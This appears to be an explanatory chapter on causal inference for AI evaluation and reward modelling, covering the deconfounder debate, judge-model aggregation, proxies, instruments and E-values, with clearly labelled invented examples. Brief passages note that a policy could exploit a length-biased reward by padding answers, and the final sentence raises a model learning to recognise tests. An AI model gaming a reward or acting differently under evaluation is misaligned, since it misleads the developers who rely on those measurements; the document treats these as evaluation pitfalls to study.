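Wang and Blei (2018), in *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*, ask how much each actor adds to a film's revenue. Genre is a common cause, because it affects both who is in the cast and how much the film earns. Even if nobody recorded the genre, the cast lists contain traces of it, since actors who specialise in action films often appear together. Wang and Blei's method, the deconfounder, uses those traces in three steps:

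- Fit a factor model to the cast lists, ignoring revenue. The model gives each film i a hidden value z_i such that, among films with the same value, the actors appear independently of one another: p(a_i1, …, a_im | z_i) = Π_j p(a_ij | z_i). Here a_ij is 1 if actor j is in film i and 0 otherwise.
- Estimate z_i for each film from its cast.
- Predict revenue from the cast and the estimated z_i together, for example with the sum β·a + γ·z. The coefficients β are the actors' estimated effects.

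If the factor model had missed a common cause of several actors' appearances, those appearances would still be correlated among films with the same z. A model that removes all such correlation should therefore have captured every common cause of this kind. An analyst can check the model by hiding part of each cast and seeing how well the model predicts it. But no check can rule out a hidden variable that affects revenue and only one actor's appearances, so the method has to assume there is none. It also needs overlap between the casts and the values of z.

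The company in the jargon example could try the same method, although this is an invented illustration, not a published study. It would list dozens of features of the comparisons each rater saw, such as technical terms, dosages, citations and formulas. Experts see many of these features together, so a factor model could give each rater a score that stands in for expertise. The reward model would then take that score as an extra input.

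### The dispute over the deconfounder

The recorded causes can reveal that a hidden variable exists without revealing how strongly it affects the outcome. D'Amour (2019), in *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, shows this with a linear model, and a small case of it is easy to work out. Suppose each of three features equals the hidden variable plus independent noise, and all these variances are 1. Each feature has a true effect β on a rating, and the hidden variable has an effect γ. A regression of the rating on the three features then gives each one the coefficient

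b = β + γ/4

If b is 0.5, the features may each have an effect of 0.5 while the hidden variable's effect, γ, is 0. The features may also have no effect while γ is 2, or a harmful effect of −0.25 each while γ is 3. All three explanations fit the data equally well, provided the ratings contain enough unexplained variation. In D'Amour's numerical example, the true effects fit the data no better than effects of the opposite sign or effects nearly twice as large.

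With m features, the error in this example is γ/(m + 1), so recording 99 features would reduce it from 0.5 to 0.02 when γ is 2. This works only if the hidden variable influences the ninety-ninth feature as strongly as the first. D'Amour describes a case in which each feature's effect and its link to the hidden variable both weaken as the analyst adds more features, so the error does not shrink relative to the effects.

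D'Amour's other counterexample concerns a hidden variable with only two values. The data don't determine how it relates to the outcome if the recorded causes leave any doubt about its value, and overlap fails if they leave none. Suppose 30% of all raters are experts, and only laypeople ever see a certain combination of features, with 60% of them approving of it. Without any expert verdicts, the share of all raters who would approve of that combination could be anything from 42% (0.7 × 60%, if no expert would) to 72% (if every expert would). The more reliably the features identify experts, the more such gaps the data will have.

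Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2019), in *Comment on "Blessings of Multiple Causes"*, reject the central argument itself. Making the causes independent of one another, they write, does not make them independent of how a person would respond to them. Their later note, *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2020), gives a tiny example with two causes and a potential outcome W, in which four cases are equally likely:

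| First cause | Second cause | W |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two causes are unrelated, so a factor model detects nothing to correct. Neither cause alone predicts W, but together they determine it completely. If W were a rater's verdict on a fixed comparison, what raters saw would be thoroughly confounded with their taste, and the deconfounder would not detect it.

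Wang and Blei (2019), in a reply also titled *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*, deny that the method has foundational errors. They stress that the causes must pinpoint the substitute, meaning that some function of the causes gives its exact value. They also advise against using the method when the causes affect one another, and accept that it increases variance while reducing bias. In *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder* (2020), they restate their assumptions, which the counterexamples violate. The variable that makes the causes independent of one another must also, together with any recorded covariates, make the whole set of causes independent of the potential outcomes.

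In an update to their note, Ogburn and colleagues accepted that the new assumptions are enough to control confounding, but argued that these assumptions make some of the original theorems impossible to apply. To adjust for a substitute f(A), an analyst needs the average outcome for each set of causes at every value of the substitute, but each set of causes allows only one value. It is like asking for the average outcome when A is 1 and A² is 10, which is impossible. Wang and Blei acknowledge this loss of overlap and rely on further assumptions to address it. One of their theorems requires the substitute to change in steps while the effects of the causes vary smoothly. Preference data can't show whether expertise and jargon meet such a condition.

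In *Naïve regression requires weaker assumptions than factor models*, Grimmer, Knox and Stewart (2020) proved that when the deconfounder's assumptions hold and the number of causes grows without limit, an ordinary regression that ignores the hidden variable also becomes unbiased. They repeated all six simulation designs used in papers on the deconfounder, and neither method was reliably better. On the film data, both methods estimated that an appearance by the comic-book writer Stan Lee, who is on screen for about 200 seconds in Marvel's films, multiplied a film's revenue more than eightfold. The deconfounder's estimates implied that Lee's cameos had earned $15.5 billion. Adjusting for each film's budget gave far more reasonable results. By the same logic, the company would do better to ask its raters their occupations.

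A later variant, *Two-way Deconfounder for Off-policy Evaluation in Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2024), limits the hidden variables in data made up of many sequences of decisions. It assumes that the number of hidden variables is proportional to the number of sequences plus the number of time points. If each sequence were one rater's work, this assumption could fit a lasting trait such as profession, or a change of guidelines that reached everyone on the same day, but not a mood that comes and goes differently for each rater.

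### Factor models of judge models' scores

Factor models do have a published use in evaluation, with a different aim. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, combine the scores of 11 to 20 small judge models, which may all share a weakness for long or polished answers. CARE treats each score as the product of the answer's true quality, some hidden confounders, and direct links between particular judges. It splits the inverse of the scores' covariance matrix into two parts:

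Θ = S − L

S, which has few non-zero entries, represents the direct links, and L, which has low rank, represents the hidden variables. In the version for continuous scores, CARE treats the strongest direction in L as quality and weights the judges accordingly.

On UltraFeedback, the average error was 0.623 points, compared with 0.686 for a plain average of the judges and 0.851 for a majority vote. The 26.8% reduction that the paper highlights is relative to the majority vote. On pairwise preferences from Reddit, the same version chose correctly 54.3% of the time, compared with 63.4% for the plain average and 69.5% for a second version.

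CARE assumes that the strongest shared direction is quality. If the judges agree about length more than about quality, CARE will reward length. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings as a check when the assumption looks doubtful. A similar doubt applies to the capability score that Ren and colleagues computed by principal components.

In *VoirDire*, Shin and Sala (2026) prove that scores alone can't separate quality from a bias the judges share, because different mixtures of the two can fit the scores equally well. The same problem arises with correctness and tone in CausalRM. To separate them, Shin and Sala alter the answers' formatting, wordiness or order of presentation while trying to keep the quality constant, and have the same judges score both versions. Quality cancels out of the difference between the two scores, which leaves the judges' response to the change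 plus some noise. VoirDire then reduces the influence of whatever responds most.

| Test | Plain average | CARE, continuous version | CARE, second version | VoirDire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, human preferences | 61.3% | 59.4% | 58.1% | 62.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | 55.1% | 57.2% | 59.6% | 64.6% |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | 71.5% | 74.7% | 73.1% | 73.9% |

VoirDire benefited from a validation set, which Shin and Sala used to choose the kinds of rewriting and the method's settings. They also concede that it is hard to guarantee that a rewrite leaves quality unchanged. If shortening an answer also removes a useful caveat, VoirDire will treat the judges' correct response to that loss as a bias.

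### Control tests and proxies

A negative control is a variable that the hidden cause affects but the treatment does not. Suppose a developer compares two releases of a model. The newer one had extra values training, but its pretraining text also contained more multiple-choice questions. The developer therefore adds a control test of geography questions in the same multiple-choice format as the safety test. The values training should not affect these answers. The safety score rises by 12 points and the control score by 9. If practice with the format raised both scores equally, it accounts for 9 of the 12 points, leaving 3 for the values training.

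The result depends heavily on the assumption that practice with the format helps equally on both tests. If it helps k times as much on the safety test as on the control, the remainder is 12 − 9k points, which is 7.5 if k is 0.5 and −1.5 if k is 1.5. The newer model may also know more geography, in which case the developer subtracts too much. Subtraction also adds noise. If each change has a standard error of 3 points, the standard error of their difference is 4.2 points, which is more than the 3 points that remain when k is 1.

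A single control isn't enough to estimate k. *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* (Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2016) shows that two independent proxies can identify the causal effect if they meet a mathematical condition on how they vary together. The analyst doesn't need to know how accurately either proxy measures the confounder. With only one proxy, the method can test whether there is any effect but can't estimate its size.

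Call the treatment A, the outcome Y, the hidden cause U and the two proxies W and Z. Among people with the same U, neither A nor Z may influence W, and Z may not influence Y except through A. The analyst then looks for a function h, often called a bridge function, that satisfies

E[Y | A, Z] = E[h(W, A) | A, Z]

Everything in this equation except h is observable. The average outcome if everyone received treatment a is then the average of h(W, a) over the whole population.

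The jargon example shows how this works, again with invented numbers. The company still doesn't know who is an expert, but every rater took a short vocabulary quiz at sign-up (W), and the company knows who came through a hospital's mailing list (Z). Among the 500 raters who compared a jargon-rich answer with a plain one, it finds the following:

| Recruited through | Raters | Passed the quiz | Preferred jargon |
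|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital list | 400 | 74% | 75% |
| Elsewhere | 100 | 44% | 50% |

Let h₁ be the value of the function for raters who passed and h₀ the value for those who failed. The bridge equation has to hold in both rows:

0.74 h₁ + 0.26 h₀ = 0.75
0.44 h₁ + 0.56 h₀ = 0.50

The solution is h₁ = 0.967 and h₀ = 0.133. Half of all 1,000 raters passed the quiz, so the estimate for the whole pool is the average of these two numbers, 55%. This is the correct answer, which the raw figure of 70% missed. (The table assumes that 80% of experts and 20% of laypeople pass the quiz, and that 90% of experts and 40% of laypeople come from the hospital list. The company needs none of these four figures.)

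The corrected estimate is less precise than the raw percentage, with a standard error of about 5 points instead of 2. The standard error would be larger if the pass rates in the two rows were closer together, and if they were equal, the equations would have no unique solution. The estimate would be wrong if the hospital list attracted people who like formal writing for reasons unrelated to expertise, because Z would then affect the verdict directly. The company can't test for this without knowing who the experts are.

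D'Amour compared estimates with and without proxies on 15,000 simulated records. Without proxies, a weak penalty in the fitting procedure could move the estimate almost anywhere in the range consistent with the data. With two proxies, the penalty hardly mattered, although the estimates still varied considerably between runs. In a related setting, *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) uses past and present observations as proxies for a hidden state to identify the expected reward.

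### Random instructions as instruments

An instrument is a variable that changes the suspected cause, has no common cause with the outcome, and affects the outcome only through the suspected cause. A developer who wants to know whether raters reward length could, hypothetically, toss a coin for each prompt and instruct the model to write a longer answer if it lands heads. The estimated effect of length is

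(win rate with the instruction − win rate without it) / (average length with it − average length without it)

If the instruction adds 100 words and raises the win rate from 50% to 54%, the estimate is 4 percentage points per 100 words. Prompt difficulty and the model's usual effort can't bias this estimate because they don't affect the coin flip that decides whether the instruction is given.

The estimate fails if the model fills the extra space with useful facts. Suppose 100 empty words add 1 point and the facts add 3. The formula attributes all 4 points to length. Randomisation can't prevent this error, because the coin toss causes both changes. The error grows when the instruction barely changes length. If the instruction adds only 10 words but improves the content enough to gain 1 point, the formula gives 10 points per 100 words, even if length itself has no effect. The developer still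 learns the instruction's total effect, which may be more useful.

Attempts to change length alone often change something else. When Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo for more detail, its answers became more informative as well as longer. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that subtracting a penalty for each token from the reward during training also shifted the model's confidence and accuracy. Both stayed at their original levels when the penalty was zero, so the penalty caused the shift.

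*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* proposes randomly assigned templates, which fix an answer's format independently of its content, as an instrument for the effect of quality on human preference. They can't serve this purpose, because a template that leaves the content alone doesn't change quality, so the denominator of the instrumental-variable estimate is zero. Any effect the template has on raters comes through the format, which is the path an instrument for quality must avoid. The templates could serve as an instrument for format, but to study quality, a developer would need a random change to the content that leaves the format alone, such as replacing a correct figure with a wrong one of the same length.

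### A simulated reward model that learns to like length

The same paper includes a simulation of a reward model misled by a hidden variable. A user's engagement, U, raises both the quality of an answer's content, C, and its length, L. The human preference is

Y = 2C + noise

so length has no effect on it at all. The reward model doesn't observe the true quality. It receives an imperfect measurement Ĉ = C + δ, along with the length. A regression of Y on these two inputs gives length a weight of about 0.53. A language model trained on this reward could raise its score indefinitely by adding words.

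The paper attributes the false weight to the common cause, but the measurement error is just as necessary. If the reward model received C without error, length would add no information about Y, and its weight would be zero. When the measurement is noisy, length adds information about quality. Suppose that U adds equally to quality and length, and that U and the separate noise terms in C, L and Ĉ all have a variance of 1. The weight on length is then 0.4. These variances are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not the paper's.

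With the same variances, a held-out test would favour the faulty reward model, because predicting quality from both length and Ĉ leaves 0.60 of the variance unexplained, compared with 0.67 for Ĉ alone. Length helps predict quality as long as nobody adds words on purpose.

The paper's "causal" reward model has a length weight of about zero. To fit this model, the paper removes from both Ĉ and Y whatever length can predict, then relates the remainders to each other. In a linear model, this gives Ĉ exactly the same weight as the ordinary regression did. The reward stops depending on length because the final formula leaves length out. That is correct here because the simulation was built so that length doesn't matter. But the procedure would have left length out even if people had valued it, so the result is not evidence that the method can detect whether people value length.

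The simulation doesn't include an instrument, but a random change in length would work well as one. Adding words at random would leave C and therefore Y unchanged, so the estimated effect of length would correctly be zero. Random assignment would break the link with the hidden variable, as it does when Kobalczyk and van der Schaar randomise the type of prompt.

### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

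When none of these methods is available, an analyst can still work out which conclusions are consistent with the data. D'Amour recommends this kind of sensitivity analysis in place of a single estimate that rests on strong assumptions. In the jargon example, 70% of the 500 raters who saw the contrast preferred jargon. The other 500 never saw it, and anything from none to all of them might have preferred jargon, so the share for the whole pool must be between 35% and 85%. This range contains the true value of 55%, but it doesn't show whether most raters prefer jargon. If the company assumes that the two halves differ by at most 30 points, the range narrows to between 55% and 85%. The true value is at the lower end of this range because the halves differ by exactly 30 points.

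Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced a more compact measure, the E-value, in 2017. Suppose that 90% of a new model's answers are safe, compared with 60% of an old model's. The ratio of the two rates, RR, is 1.5, and the E-value is

RR + √(RR(RR − 1)) = 1.5 + √0.75 ≈ 2.37

The formula comes from a limit on how large a ratio confounding can create. Let R₁ be how many times more common some hidden condition is with the new model than with the old, and R₂ how many times more likely a safe answer is when the condition is present. The condition alone can produce a ratio of at most

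R₁R₂ / (R₁ + R₂ − 1)

The E-value is the shared value of R₁ and R₂ at which this limit equals the observed ratio. If one is smaller than the E-value, the other must be larger.

An invented example illustrates a confounder of this strength. Suppose the rates come from ordinary use, and the two models have different users. All the requests to the new model are mild, but only 42% of those to the old one are. Both models answer 90% of mild requests safely and 38% of provocative ones. The new model's safe-answer rate is then 90% and the old model's is about 60%, although the two are equally safe. Mild requests are about 2.37 times as common with the new model as with the old one, and safe answers are about 2.37 times as common after mild requests as after provocative ones.

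An E-value of 2.37 is the minimum strength a confounder would need to explain away the result. It doesn't measure how likely such a confounder is, so somebody who knows how people came to use each model has to judge whether one that strong is plausible. It might well be if the developer offered the new model only to its own staff.

The E-value also depends on which outcome one counts. Expressed as unsafe rates, the same results are 10% and 40%, a ratio of 4, which gives an E-value of 7.46. Both E-values are correct because they measure the confounder's effect on different scales, but the second makes the finding look much more robust. An E-value can still be informative. For example, Black raters in Homan and colleagues' study called the lynching conversation unsafe 1.94 times as often as White raters did. A difference of that size could not produce a ratio of 4, even if only Black raters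 had judged the old model and only White raters the new one.

Random error has to be considered separately. With 100 answers from each model, the 95% interval for the ratio of safe answers runs from 1.26 to 1.78. The E-value for the lower end is 1.84, so a weaker confounder would be enough to make the result compatible with no difference.

The E-value covers only confounding. It does not account for discarded records, test questions that leaked into the training data, or a judge model that mistakes polite answers for safe ones. If a developer gives both models the same prompts, the kind of request can't be a confounder. Even then, a very large E-value would not rule out that the new model had merely learned to recognise tests.
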